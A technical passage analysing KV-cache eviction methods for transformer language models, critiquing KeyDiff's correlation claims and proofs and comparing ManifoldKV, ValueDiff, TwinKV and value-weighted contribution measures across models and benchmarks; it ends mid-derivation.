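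Park and colleagues report no control for position, so we don't know how much of the 0.94 comes from it. Their code is proprietary, so outsiders cannot check how they ran the calculation. A simple control would be to use only the last few queries, which can all see nearly the whole text, and to compare KeyDiff with a ranking based on position alone.

**Missing layers.** The table has 24 entries, but the model's configuration file on Hugging Face lists 28 layers. The model also has 24 query heads, so the entries could be mislabelled heads. However, the values decline fairly steadily from the 13th entry to the last, which fits layers better because heads have no natural order. If the last four layers are missing and continue the decline, the true mean is slightly lower. Even values of 0.85 for all four would reduce the mean only to 0.93.

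The 0.94 figure is good evidence that unusual keys get more attention overall in one Llama model on one kind of prompt, but it doesn't establish how well KeyDiff predicts what a particular query will attend to.

### What the lemma proves

Park and colleagues support the correlation with two theoretical results, a lemma and a theorem. The lemma is about whether a key with a large attention weight must point towards the query. Let the query have length 1, let M be an upper limit on the length of the keys, and let one key have weight w in competition with n others. As n goes to infinity, the lemma states that

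cos(key, query) ≥ −log(1 − w) / (2M) − 1

Here log is the natural logarithm. A bound of −0.5, say, would allow the key to point well away from the query, so the lemma guarantees a positive cosine only when the right-hand side is above 0, which requires

w > 1 − e^(−2M)

If M = 1, the key needs more than 86.5% of the attention. If M = 5, it needs more than 99.995%.

An intermediate line of the proof is much stronger, because it keeps the number of competing keys:

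cos(key, query) ≥ (log n + log w − log(1 − w)) / M − 1

The log n belongs there because a key has to outscore its competitors by more when there are more of them. This version guarantees a positive cosine if w > 1 / (1 + n e^(−M)). The minimum weights are:

| M | Lemma | Intermediate line, n = 1,000 | Intermediate line, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.865 | 0.003 | 0.0003 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.129 | 0.015 |
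| 10 | 0.999999998 | 0.957 | 0.688 |
| 20 | 1 − 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.999998 | 0.99998 |

With M = 5 and 10,000 other keys, 1.5% of the attention is enough, whereas the lemma requires nearly all of it. The proof loses this advantage in its next step, where it replaces the w in log w with the smallest weight that the length limit allows. That weight is proportional to 1/(n + 1), so log n almost exactly cancels.

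Realistic values of M are at the bottom of the table. *Attention under Bounded Key-Query Similarity* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) puts the limits on key and query length at around 15 to 20 in models with 128 coordinates per key. The lemma assumes a query of length 1 and no division by √d, so M has to include both the actual query length and the division. This gives 15 × 15 / √128 ≈ 20 at the low end and about 35 at the high end. At these values, even the intermediate line guarantees almost nothing. At M = 20, the lemma implies only that a key with 90% of the attention has a cosine of at least −0.94 to the query.

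The limit causes a further problem. If no key is longer than M, the largest possible weight is

e^(2M) / (e^(2M) + n)

which falls towards 0 as n grows. With M = 5 and ten million other keys, no key can have more than about 0.2% of the attention. A key therefore can't keep a fixed weight while n goes to infinity, as the lemma assumes. As its weight falls towards 0, the bound falls towards −1, which is true of any cosine.

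The lemma can also be false for negative cosines. The tiny key that receives 75% of the attention points directly away from the query, so its cosine is −1, but with M = 8 the lemma implies a cosine of at least −0.91. The intermediate line relies on the same faulty step, but it holds whenever its right-hand side is positive.

A more useful bound needs no limit on length. The exponential function is convex, so the sum of n exponentials is at least n times the exponential of the average score. It follows that

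key's score − average score of the other keys ≥ log( n w / (1 − w) )

In the four-token example, token 1 scores 3.5 above the average of the other three, and the bound is 3.42. A token with 1% of the attention among 10,000 others must score at least 4.6 above their average. That average is the query's dot product with the mean of the other keys (after scaling), so a key with much more than an even share of the attention must lie further in the query's direction than that mean does. The key can still point away from the query, and so have a negative score, if the other scores are lower.

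### What the theorem proves, and its converse

The theorem's upper limit on the cosine between a key and the mean key, 1 − (β − α)²/2, is close to the best possible, but it is weak unless β and α, the cosines of the key and the mean key to the query, are far from 0. With α = −0.3 and β = 0.3, the key and the mean key can have a cosine of 0.82. This happens when all three vectors lie in one plane, with the mean key 107 degrees from the query and the other key 73 degrees from it on the same side, so the two keys are only about 35 degrees apart. A key that points towards the query can therefore be more similar to the mean key than token 2 is in the example (0.80), and KeyDiff would delete it first.

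Cosines between keys and queries are also usually small. Chen and colleagues report that, apart from the sink, they are small even for the best-matched pairs. Park and colleagues, however, conclude from their lemma that a key with a large weight must be approximately collinear with the query.

KeyDiff also depends on the converse of the theorem: it needs unusual keys to point towards the query, or at least to score higher than the rest. One can see when this is true by splitting a key's cosine to the query into two parts. Let c be the key's cosine to the mean key. Let p be its cosine to the part of the query that is at right angles to the mean key. Then

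cos(key, query) = α × c + √(1 − α²) × p

KeyDiff measures c and knows nothing about p. In the four-token example, α is −0.45, and the two parts are:

| Token | Part from c | Part from p | Cosine to the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| 2 | −0.36 | −0.54 | −0.89 |
| 3 | −0.42 | −0.28 | −0.71 |
| 4 | −0.45 | 0.00 | −0.45 |

The part of the cosine from c ranks the tokens in KeyDiff's order, but the part from p ranks tokens 2, 3 and 4 in the opposite order and varies more, so it determines the result. Even for the sink, most of the cosine comes from p.

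The same may be true of real sinks. Su and colleagues describe sink keys as having a cosine close to 0 to the mean key, which makes them roughly perpendicular to it rather than opposite. The part from c is then about 0. This is higher than the negative value for an ordinary key, but a strongly positive cosine to the query has to come from p.

If the query points directly away from the mean key, α is −1, the part from p disappears, and the most unusual key always has the highest cosine to the query. Otherwise, KeyDiff works if p varies little from key to key. The example is especially hard because it has only two coordinates, so any part of a key that is not along the mean key must lie along a single other direction. With 128 coordinates, a key can be unusual in many directions, and a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.09 to any given one. An unusual key will then often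 have a p close to 0 and a higher score than ordinary keys, because its part from c is less negative than theirs. Real keys are not random, so this is at best a partial explanation of the high correlation. Averaging over many queries would also help, since the parts of the queries at right angles to the mean key partly cancel out.

A key that receives far more than its share of attention must provably differ from the mean key in the direction of the query. Park and colleagues observed the converse in trained models, where unusual keys tend to receive high weights. Apart from the correlations, their direct evidence is that the most unusual key in each head points towards the mean query. This is only one key per head, and often it is probably the sink.

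The observation is likely to hold only in models where α is well below 0. Chen and colleagues measured the cosine between the mean query and the mean key in four layers of three models, each with 8 billion parameters. The averages ranged from −0.73 to −0.58 in Llama 3.1, from −0.72 to −0.61 in Ministral 3, and from −0.15 to 0.07 in Qwen3. In Qwen3, the part from c is therefore close to 0 for a typical query, and an unusual key has little or no advantage. *ValueDiff* (Park, Choi and Lee, 2026) likewise found that the mean key is a good reference point when the first token's key points away from the mean of the other keys, and a poor one otherwise.

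## Why key geometry and attention can come apart

The attention formula allows keys and queries to be opposed, as in Llama models, or nearly perpendicular, as in Qwen3. Changing a working model's keys can make KeyDiff's ranking right, wrong or impossible to compute while leaving every attention weight exactly the same.

### Changing the keys without changing the weights

Adding the same vector to every key in the cache changes the angles between the keys but leaves the attention weights unchanged for every query. Subtracting the mean key is one example.

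In the four-token example, adding (5, 0) to every key gives (7, 0.5), (3, 1), (3.5, 1.5) and (4, 2). All four scores rise by 5, so the attention weights don't change, but the Spearman's rho between KeyDiff's ranking and those weights rises from 0.2 to 1. Adding (−10, 3) instead lowers rho to −0.4, and KeyDiff would then delete the sink if it had room for only two tokens. The table gives the angle between each key and the mean key, and KeyDiff keeps the tokens with the largest angles. The last column is for a second kind of change, explained below.

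| Token | Attention weight | Original keys | (5, 0) added | (−10, 3) added | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.911 | 102.5° | 11.9° | 1.8° | 52.1° |
| 2 | 0.017 | 36.9° | 2.5° | 3.4° | 71.6° |
| 3 | 0.027 | 18.4° | 7.3° | 0.4° | 26.6° |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.0° | 10.6° | 2.6° | 0.0° |
| Spearman's rho | | 0.2 | 1.0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Subtracting the mean key from every key is the most problematic shift for KeyDiff. The new mean key is the zero vector, which has no direction, so its cosine with any token's key is undefined.

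Some models add the same learned bias vector to every key. Without rotary encoding, this is exactly the shift above, so the bias doesn't affect attention or the training loss. With rotary encoding, the model adds the bias and then rotates each key by an angle that depends on its position. The bias's effect on a score then depends on how far apart the two tokens are, so the softmax no longer cancels it. It still nearly cancels only in the slowest coordinate pairs, which barely rotate over a few hundred tokens. Adding a fixed vector to every key after rotation would leave attention unchanged, but the model's own bias can't produce that shift.

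The second kind of change is a linear map. Let A be any invertible matrix. Replace every key k with Ak and every query q with A⁻ᵀq, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A's inverse. The scores stay the same:

(A⁻ᵀq) · (Ak) = qᵀA⁻¹Ak = q · k

For the last column of the table, A replaces each key's second coordinate with the first coordinate plus twice the second. The keys become (2, 3), (−2, 0), (−1.5, 1.5) and (−1, 3), and the query happens to remain (1, 0). Token 2 now has the most unusual key, even though it gets the least attention.

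In a model without rotary encoding, multiplying the key matrix by an invertible matrix A and the query matrix by A⁻ᵀ changes the parameters but not the function the model computes. With 128 coordinates per key, A has 128² = 16,384 entries to choose.

Rotary encoding removes most of this freedom. The scores stay the same at every distance only if applying A before a rotary rotation gives the same result as applying it after. Each coordinate pair rotates at its own speed, so A can't mix pairs and can only rotate and scale within each one. That leaves an angle and a scale factor for each of the 64 pairs. A's rotations don't change the angles between keys, but its scaling can. For example, doubling one pair in every key and halving it in every query preserves all the scores but gives that pair more weight in every key's cosine with the mean key.

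All these versions of a model have the same training loss, so which one training produces depends on the initial parameters, the optimiser and any penalty on large parameters. The link between unusual keys and attention is therefore only a tendency among trained models, and researchers have to measure it in each one.

Some geometric scores are unaffected by one of the two changes. Straight-line (Euclidean) distance to the mean key ignores shifts, because a shift moves the key and the mean equally. Chari and Van Durme (2025), in *Compactor*, use a score that ignores linear maps, the leverage score. If K is the matrix with one key per row, the leverage score of a key k is

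kᵀ (KᵀK)⁻¹ k

A key's leverage score is high when few other keys share its direction. Replacing every key k with Ak leaves the scores unchanged, because the A's cancel. In the example, the scores are 0.76, 0.36, 0.33 and 0.55, and their rho with the attention weights is 0.8. Subtracting the mean key first would also make the scores unaffected by adding the same vector to every key, but tokens 2 and 4 would then tie at 0.58, although token 4 gets 2.7 times as much attention as token 2. Even then, the scores would not depend on the query.

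Chari and Van Durme add leverage to a score based on attention weights rather than replacing it, because a key that few queries have matched may hold information found nowhere else in the cache. They approximate leverage with a random projection of the pre-rotation keys, so it is only approximately invariant to linear maps.

### Key length and ManifoldKV

The cosine between a key and the mean key doesn't depend on the key's length. Datta, Neeraj and colleagues (2026) point out in *ManifoldKV* that a key pointing the same way as the mean key has a cosine of 1 with it, whether it is ten times as long or one tenth as long. KeyDiff would delete either key early. ManifoldKV instead keeps the tokens whose keys are furthest from the mean key in Euclidean distance.

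Datta and colleagues tested ManifoldKV mainly with Llama-3.1-8B on RULER, a benchmark of synthetic long-text tasks such as finding hidden facts. When they deleted 20% of the tokens, ManifoldKV and KeyDiff scored almost the same, 95.73% and 95.66%. Both used AdaKV, a system that gives some heads more room in the cache than others. ManifoldKV did better on a harder task, three-key retrieval, where several important tokens must all be kept. With half of an 8,000-token text deleted, ManifoldKV scored 92.4% and KeyDiff 77.0%. With 40% deleted, the scores were 96.8% and 92.8%. Datta and colleagues attribute the gap to important keys that point in similar directions but differ in length.

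They also report that, without AdaKV, Euclidean distance scores 92.7% and cosine 52.8%, but this 40-point gap is probably an error. Elsewhere they report 92.93% for KeyDiff, which uses cosine, without AdaKV, and 52.8% for a different method that ranks tokens by key length alone.

ManifoldKV's accuracy fell from 82.3% at 32,000 tokens to 35.2% at 64,000, where KeyDiff still had 81.1%. Datta and colleagues attribute this drop to dilution, meaning that a long text covers so many topics that the average of its keys no longer represents anything in particular. When they measured each key's distance from the mean of its own 4,096-token window, accuracy at 64,000 tokens rose to 84.3%.

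Dilution can't be the whole explanation, because KeyDiff also compares every key with an average over the full text. The formula for the distance suggests another cause. With μ for the mean key,

|k − μ|² = |k|² − 2 |k| |μ| cos(k, μ) + |μ|²

If μ is long, the cosine strongly affects the distance. If μ is short, the distance is roughly the key's own length, so ManifoldKV keeps the longest keys. In Llama-2, keeping the longest keys reduced retrieval accuracy almost to zero. Rotary encoding probably shortens the mean key as a text grows, because rotated keys from distant positions partly cancel when averaged. The length of μ does not affect KeyDiff's ranking, which would explain why KeyDiff kept working. A short window also has a longer mean key, so the recovery with windows fits either explanation. Plotting the length of the mean key against the length of the text would help decide between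 them.

Other tests found Euclidean distance much worse than cosine on Llama models, even for shorter texts. In the KeyDiff paper, Park and colleagues tried both on LongBench with Llama-3.2-3B, which averaged 42.71 with its full cache. With the cache limited to 2,048 tokens, Euclidean distance scored 13.68 and cosine scored 35.09. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, the scores were 29.53 and 42.40.

Datta and colleagues deleted tokens after the model had read the whole text, scoring all the keys at once and keeping 50% to 80% of them. Park and colleagues deleted tokens block by block and kept a fixed number, often a small part of the text. When deletion is repeated, a bad choice also affects the mean key used for the next choice.

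The gap between Euclidean distance and cosine depends heavily on how many tokens are deleted. In *ValueDiff*, a later paper by KeyDiff's lead author, Park and colleagues tested both methods, also deleting tokens after every block. On 8,000-token RULER texts with Llama 3.1-8B, Euclidean distance preserved 84.9% of the full-cache score and cosine preserved 95.2% when the cache had room for 4,096 tokens. With room for 2,048, the figures were 60.9% and 89.6%, so halving the cache nearly tripled the gap.

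Losing the sink may explain part of the rest. In the *ValueDiff* tests, every method had to keep the first token and the latest 128. With a 4,096-token cache, Euclidean distance preserved 77% of Llama-3.2-3B's LongBench score in those tests, compared with 49% in the KeyDiff paper, which had no such rule. The *ValueDiff* tests weren't simply easier, because KeyDiff did worse in them than in its own paper (85% against 94%).

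Datta and colleagues also measured how well the two scores agree with attention. Spearman's rho was 0.08 for ManifoldKV and 0.21 for KeyDiff, far below the 0.94 that the KeyDiff paper reports. The reason for the difference is unclear because Datta and colleagues don't describe how they combined queries, heads and layers, but averaging over queries may have raised the KeyDiff paper's figure. When they kept 20% of the tokens by each method, 22% of the selections were tokens that only attention picked, which had high attention but ordinary keys.

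ManifoldKV's scores are almost unrelated to attention, but at moderate lengths it works as well as KeyDiff. A method's success at compression is therefore weak evidence that its scores correlate with attention.

### Models with weak sinks

*ValueDiff* compares key geometry across eleven models, seven of them sink-suppressed. These seven weaken sinks in four ways:

- Qwen3 and Gemma3 normalise queries and keys, rescaling each to a standard length.
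- Qwen3.5 uses gated attention, which can reduce a head's output directly, so the head doesn't need a sink to absorb spare attention.
- GPT-OSS-20B adds a learned score to each head's softmax, and this takes up spare weight that would otherwise go to a token.
- Gemma2 limits how large a score can get by passing it through a function that levels off.

In the last two designs, shifting all keys by the same vector can also change the attention weights. The shift adds a constant to every token's score. In GPT-OSS-20B, this changes the token scores relative to the learned score. In Gemma2, it changes the differences between token scores, because the model's function compresses large scores more than small ones. Linear maps still leave the weights unchanged in both designs because they preserve the scores.

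For each of these models, Park and colleagues measured the first token's sink rate, which is the share of heads in which that token receives a weight above 0.3. They also measured the cosine between the first token's key and the mean of all the other keys, which is negative if the first key points away from the rest. The sink rate for the Llama 3 models is 0.86 to 0.90 in the paper's main text but 0.80 and 0.84 in its appendix. The table uses the appendix, which covers all eleven models.

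The last three columns show the percentage of the full-cache score that each method preserved on 8,000-token RULER texts when the cache could hold 2,048 tokens. ValueDiff ignores keys and keeps the tokens whose value vectors are furthest from the mean value vector.

| Model | Sink rate | First key's cosine | KeyDiff | ManifoldKV | ValueDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.80 | −0.60 | 89.6 | 60.9 | 88.1 |
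| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.84 | −0.59 | 92.9 | 40.5 | 88.8 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.46 | −0.35 | 96.4 | 50.6 | 89.6 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.54 | −0.42 | 99.0 | 66.0 | 99.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.55 | 0.18 | 89.6 | 92.7 | 95.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.27 | 0.56 | 81.7 | 87.1 | 87.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.02 | 0.12 | 93.3 | 92.5 | 97.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.01 | 0.14 | 91.9 | 92.1 | 95.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.03 | 0.66 | 88.9 | 68.5 | 91.3 |
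| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.45 | 0.09 | 39.8 | 34.4 | 41.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 | 0.34 | 31.9 | 13.1 | 21.8 |

Excluding Qwen2.5, KeyDiff beats ValueDiff only in the models where the first key's cosine is negative, which are both Llama models and Gemma2-2B. In Gemma2-9B, the two methods perform almost equally well.

Park and colleagues explain this by how well the mean key serves as a reference point, which they think depends on the first key. But one key among thousands hardly moves the mean. The first key's cosine is more likely a symptom of how training arranges all the keys and queries in a head with a strong sink.

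KeyDiff can capture only part of a key's cosine to the query. That part is α × c, where α is the mean key's cosine to the query and c is the key's cosine to the mean key. In Llama 3.1, the average α is roughly −0.65, so a first key with c = −0.60 gains about 0.39 from this part, while an ordinary key with c = 0.8 loses 0.52. An ordinary key with a lower c loses less, only 0.33 at c = 0.5. This difference among ordinary keys matters because every method in these tests had to keep the first token, so finding it gave KeyDiff no advantage. In Qwen3, where α is near 0, these differences almost vanish.

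In Qwen3-4B, the first token receives 41% of the attention on average, although its key has a slightly positive cosine (0.18) with the mean of the other keys. That key may still be unusual, since 0.18 is low if most keys have a cosine of 0.8, but it doesn't point away from the others as the first token's key does in Llama.

KeyDiff still works without strong sinks, though less well. On RULER, it preserved about as much of the score in Qwen3.5, which has almost no sinks, as in Llama. On LongBench, with room for 4,096 tokens, KeyDiff preserved an average of 84% in the two Llama models and 81% in the five sink-suppressed models tested, while ValueDiff rose from 74.5% to 92%. Key geometry loses its lead mostly because value geometry becomes much more useful. KeyDiff weakened more on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems where most of the cache fills up as the model writes its answer. With room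 for a quarter of the usual length, it preserved 65% and 69% in the two Qwen3.5 models, compared with 84% and 92% for ValueDiff.

The contrast was sharper in tests without protected tokens. In *Small Frequency Corrections Can Change What Survives KV Cache Compression*, Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026) deleted half of each text after the model had read all of it. On LongBench, KeyDiff preserved 97% of the full score in Llama-3.1-8B and 69% in Qwen3-4B. On LooGLE, another long-document benchmark, it preserved 90% and 57%, respectively.

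*ValueDiff* also links the results to the spread of the value vectors divided by the spread of the keys. Value geometry tends to do better when this ratio is high, and the paper treats 1 as the boundary between high and low ratios. This boundary has no special meaning in the attention formula, because doubling every key and halving every query would halve the ratio without changing any output. ValueDiff also beats KeyDiff on Gemma3-4B, even though that model's ratio is 0.67.

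Methods that use key length vary much more between architectures. Keeping the shortest keys preserved 91.8% of the RULER score in Llama 3.1-8B, slightly more than KeyDiff, but only 11.9% in Gemma3-4B. ManifoldKV did well in the two models with normalised keys and poorly in the other models outside the Qwen3.5 family. If all keys had the same length, Euclidean distance and cosine would rank them identically, so it makes sense that ManifoldKV and KeyDiff give closer results where the model controls key length.

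None of the scores that Park and colleagues tried worked well on Qwen2.5. With room for 2,048 tokens, no method preserved more than 41.1% in the 3B model or 32.4% in the 7B model, and methods based on attention weights did worse than KeyDiff. In these models, the sink rate and the spread of values relative to keys both vary sharply from one layer to the next. Seven or eight query heads also share each stored key, compared with three or four in the Llama models. Park and colleagues suspect that this leaves few tokens the model can do without.

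Even so, Qwen2.5's cache can be compressed. Chari and Van Durme tested Compactor on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models and report that it matched full-cache performance on LongBench with 63% less cache memory on average. Compactor scores the text after the model has read all of it and adjusts how much it deletes for each text, so the failure may come partly from deleting after every block and from the fixed limit.

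### Unusual keys and rare keys

KeyDiff doesn't check whether an unusual key has near-copies elsewhere in the text. Chen and colleagues measured this directly in their method, TwinKV. For each key, they counted the other keys more than 32 tokens away whose cosine similarity to it was above 0.85.

Near-copies were uncommon. In Llama-3.2-1B on RULER texts, 73% of the tokens had no similar distant key (excluding the first 4 tokens and the last 64, which TwinKV always keeps). This is compatible with the finding that most keys cluster around the mean key. Two keys that each have a cosine of 0.8 to the mean, and otherwise point in unrelated directions, have a cosine of only 0.64 to each other. The count also depends on position because it uses keys after rotation, so the same word in two distant places can have quite different keys.

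TwinKV multiplies the squared length of a token's value vector by a rarity factor:

rarity = 1 − log(c + 1) / log(N + 1)

Here c is the number of similar distant keys and N is the number of tokens in the text. In a text of 8,000 tokens, the factor is 1 for a key with no similar distant keys, 0.92 for a key with one, and 0.73 for a key with ten.

These factors averaged 0.95, and using them changed only 7% of the unprotected tokens kept, compared with ranking by value length alone. With 75% of the tokens deleted, they raised Llama-3.2-1B's RULER score from 32.1 to 37.6. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the counts among the tokens of each head, the score fell to 30.2, so the gain depended on which keys had near-copies. Most of the gain also disappeared in a stricter control that replaced the same number of tokens with others of similar value length and position.

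Keeping tokens by rarity alone did much worse than KeyDiff. With half the tokens deleted, it scored 50.1 on RULER in the same model, compared with 65.3 for KeyDiff and 61.6 for TwinKV. The comparison is rough because most tokens tie on rarity, and ties are broken by position. It still suggests that KeyDiff doesn't work merely by keeping rare keys.

The rarity factor had mixed results outside RULER. On 32 LooGLE summaries with 75% of the tokens deleted, shuffled counts scored higher than the real ones, by 2.1 points in Qwen3-4B and 1.3 in Llama-3.2-1B. On LongBench with half the tokens deleted, the rarity factor raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by 0.6 points and lowered Qwen3-4B's by 1.5. The type of task may explain the difference. Many RULER questions ask for a detail that appears once in a long text, whereas a summary has to cover the topics that recur throughout the document.

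## How values turn an attention weight into a contribution

An attention weight affects a head's output only through the value it multiplies. Write vⱼ for token j's projected value, meaning its value vector after the head's output matrix. The head's output at position i is then

oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Each token supplies one term of this sum, so a token with a small weight can supply most of the output if its projected value is long enough.

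Suppose the projected values in the four-token example are (−0.02, 0.01), (1, 1), (1, −1) and (3, 1). The output is then (0.162, 0.044). Token 1, the sink, has 91% of the weight but contributes a term of length 0.020, while token 4, with less than 5%, contributes a term of length 0.143.

### Weight times value length

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring a token's contribution to the output by the length of its term in the weighted sum, which is the attention weight times the length of the projected value. Setting the token's value to zero while keeping the weights fixed would move the output by this same distance.

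They tested the measure on BERT, an early transformer that fills in missing words, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT gives very large weights to the marker that separates two passages, yet in earlier work, changing those weights hardly affected its predictions. This is because large weights on separators tended to go with short projected values, so the two largely cancelled out. Spearman's rho between the weight and the length of the projected value was −0.69 for separators, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06, or almost no correlation, for ordinary tokens.

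Common words also had short values. The rho between a word's frequency rank and its average value length was 0.75, compared with 0.06 for its average weight. In BERT, then, common words contribute less because their values are short, which a heatmap of attention weights would not show.

*Attention Score is not All You Need for Token Importance Indicator* applied the same idea to cache eviction. In most heads of LLaMA2-7B-chat from layer 3 to layer 31, the two sink tokens had value vectors close to zero. The paper's method, VATP, multiplies a token's accumulated attention weight by the length of its value vector and evicts the tokens with the lowest products. With half the cache deleted, VATP beat H2O and Scissorhands, which use only attention weights, on 12 to 14 of 16 LongBench tasks. The margins were small. On LLaMA2-7B-chat, the average score over the 16 tasks rose from 31.8 with H2O to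 32.2 with VATP.

Other results on eviction are mixed. *KVCompose* (2025) found that value lengths range from about 1 to 100, but ranking tokens by attention weight alone was still reliable. Mai and Kim (2026), in *Reformulating KV Cache Eviction Problem for Long-Context LLM Inference*, got a larger gain by multiplying weights by projected lengths and letting all heads and layers draw on the same cache space. With room for 128 tokens per head on average, Llama-3.1-8B scored 45.2 on LongBench, compared with 43.1 for the best of five other methods and 49.5 with the full cache. Some of this gain may come from how the method divides the space.

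Which values are longest can depend on whether they are measured before or after the output matrix. Multiplying the value matrix by any invertible matrix and the output matrix by its inverse leaves the model's function unchanged but can change which raw values are longest, much as a linear map can change which keys are unusual. It doesn't change the projected values.

A token's weight times the length of its projected value can also depend on an arbitrary choice of bias in models like BERT, which add a learned bias vector to every value and another to the layer's output. Because a head's attention weights add up to 1, adding any vector to all of its projected values and subtracting the same vector from the output bias leaves the model's output unchanged. In the example, adding (1, 0) to all four projected values would raise the sink's weight times length from 0.020, the lowest of the four,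 to 0.892, the highest. Llama models have no output bias to absorb such a shift, so zero is a less arbitrary reference point for their values.

### Adding direction: the contribution weight

A long term can still have little effect on the output if other terms cancel it. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, therefore measure how far each term extends in the direction of the output:

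cᵢⱼ = (oᵢ · aᵢⱼvⱼ) / |oᵢ|²

The terms add up to the output, and the dot product of the output with itself is |oᵢ|², so the contribution weights add up to 1. Unlike attention weights, they can be negative, which means that a token's term points against the output. Writing the dot product as lengths times a cosine splits the formula into three factors:

cᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ × (|vⱼ| / |oᵢ|) × cos(oᵢ, vⱼ)

These are the attention weight, the length of the projected value relative to the output, and the alignment between the two. For the example they are:

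| Token | Attention weight | Relative length | Alignment | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.911 | 0.13 | −0.75 | −0.09 |
| 2 | 0.017 | 8.43 | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 8.43 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.045 | 18.86 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

Token 4 supplies 85% of the output. Tokens 2 and 3 contribute about equally, because token 3's larger weight makes up for its poorer alignment. The sink's contribution is slightly negative.

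The same formula works for a whole layer if the sum of all the heads' outputs replaces the single head's output. The contribution weights then add up to 1 over all heads and tokens together, so a token in a head that hardly affects the layer gets a low score even if it dominates that head. Cunningham and Cirone use this version in most of their tests.

A token can have a contribution weight of 0 and still affect the output. Suppose three tokens each have an attention weight of 1/3, and their projected values are (0, 5), (3, −5) and (0, 0). The output is (1, 0), so the token with value (0, 5) contributes nothing by this measure. But if its value were zero, the output would be (1, −1.67), which points in a very different direction. The measure leaves out the part of a token's weighted value that is at right angles to the output, even when that part cancels parts of other tokens' values.

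Yuan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Output Projection Importance Score for Key-Value Eviction*, rank tokens for eviction by a similar projection. In one prompt to Llama-3.1-8B, with sinks excluded, the tokens that held 80% of the last token's attention supplied less than 40% of the total projection. Eviction by weight does less harm than this mismatch suggests, since the new ranking improved three existing methods by only 0.2 to 0.6 points on LongBench. The gain was large only with very small caches. With room for 32 tokens, Mistral-7B's accuracy at finding one hidden fact rose by 34 points.

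### How much of the contribution the weight explains

Cunningham and Cirone also tested how well each factor predicts the contribution weight, alone or multiplied by one of the others. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on 32 texts of up to 512 tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. For each predictor, they sampled five million data points and fitted a straight line through zero. The table gives the percentage of the variance in contribution weights that each line explained.

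| Predictor | All tokens | First token | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 5.5 | 7.9 | 44.9 |
| Relative length | 0.0 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| Alignment | 3.6 | 51.8 | 2.8 |
| Weight × relative length | 48.9 | 15.7 | 57.9 |
| Weight × alignment | 30.5 | 61.1 | 83.4 |
| Relative length × alignment | 2.0 | 72.5 | 2.1 |

The product of all three factors would explain 100%, since it is the contribution weight. The figures were nearly the same on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

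Across all tokens, the attention weight explains only 5.5% of the variation in contribution, mostly because of the sink. The first token has a very large weight but a small contribution, so its weight is almost useless as a guide, and no single line fits both it and the other tokens. Without the first token, the attention weight explains 44.9% of the variation, which makes it a rough guide to what ordinary tokens contribute.

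Cunningham and Cirone conclude that direction matters more than length. That is true of ordinary tokens, where alignment raises the figure from 44.9% to 83.4% and length only to 57.9%. But over all tokens, length helps more (48.9% against 30.5% for alignment), probably because the sink's short value is the main reason its contribution is so much smaller than its weight.

On average, the first token received 70.8% of the attention in Llama-3.1-8B and contributed 14.2% of the layer's output. The paper lists the same figures for the 3-billion-parameter model, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the figures were 63.2% and 24.3%.

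These percentages compare the attention weight with a quantity that Cunningham and Cirone computed partly from that weight. None of them measures how much the model's predictions depend on a token.

### Deletion tests without the sinks

To find out whether contribution weights identify the tokens a model needs, Cunningham and Cirone ranked the tokens in every head by four measures:

- the attention weight;
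- the weight times the projected value's length;
- that product divided by the length of the layer's output;
- the absolute size of the contribution weight.

They then zeroed the projected values of the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked tokens in every layer and measured how much perplexity rose. These are versions of the comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests.

Contribution weights did best in nearly all the comparisons, which covered Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B on GSM8K and FineWeb-Edu. Attention weights generally did worst, and adding direction brought the largest single improvement. With Llama-3.1-8B, contribution weights also allowed more removals before accuracy fell on question-answering benchmarks such as MMLU and BoolQ.

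Setting a value to zero favours measures that use values, because it removes exactly the term whose size the contribution weight measures and leaves that layer's attention weights unchanged. A test that also removed the keys could rank the four measures differently.

The main tests also never removed sink tokens, which Cunningham and Cirone identified by a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the text's opening marker. They argue that these tokens carry no meaning and that removing them would distort a comparison of semantic importance. But the main tests therefore leave out the hardest case, because attention weights and contribution weights disagree most on sink tokens.

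In an appendix, Cunningham and Cirone allowed sinks to be removed. Removing the tokens with the largest attention weights then made the models collapse immediately, whereas removing those with the largest contribution weights made them worse more gradually. Cunningham and Cirone count the collapse against attention weights, on the grounds that the largest weights were on meaningless tokens. But comprehensiveness is defined so that a larger loss is a better score, and by that measure the tokens with the largest attention weights were the ones the models depended on most.

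The opposite test also gave misleading results in Qwen3-8B, which has several sinks. Most measures ranked some of these sinks as unimportant, and removing them damaged the model early in the test. So contribution weights are better than attention weights for identifying which ordinary tokens matter, but a low contribution weight is not evidence that a model can do without a sink.

### Zeroing a value and deleting a token

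Eviction deletes a token's key as well as its value, so the remaining weights grow. Goel, Park and colleagues (2025), in *CAOTE*, work out exactly how far this moves a head's output. Let a be the deleted token's weight, v its projected value and o the original output. Without the token, the other terms add up to o − av. Their weights add up to 1 − a, so the softmax divides each of them by 1 − a to make them add up to 1 again. The new output is

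o′ = (o − av) / (1 − a)

Subtracting o gives

o′ − o = (o − av − o + ao) / (1 − a) = a / (1 − a) × (o − v)

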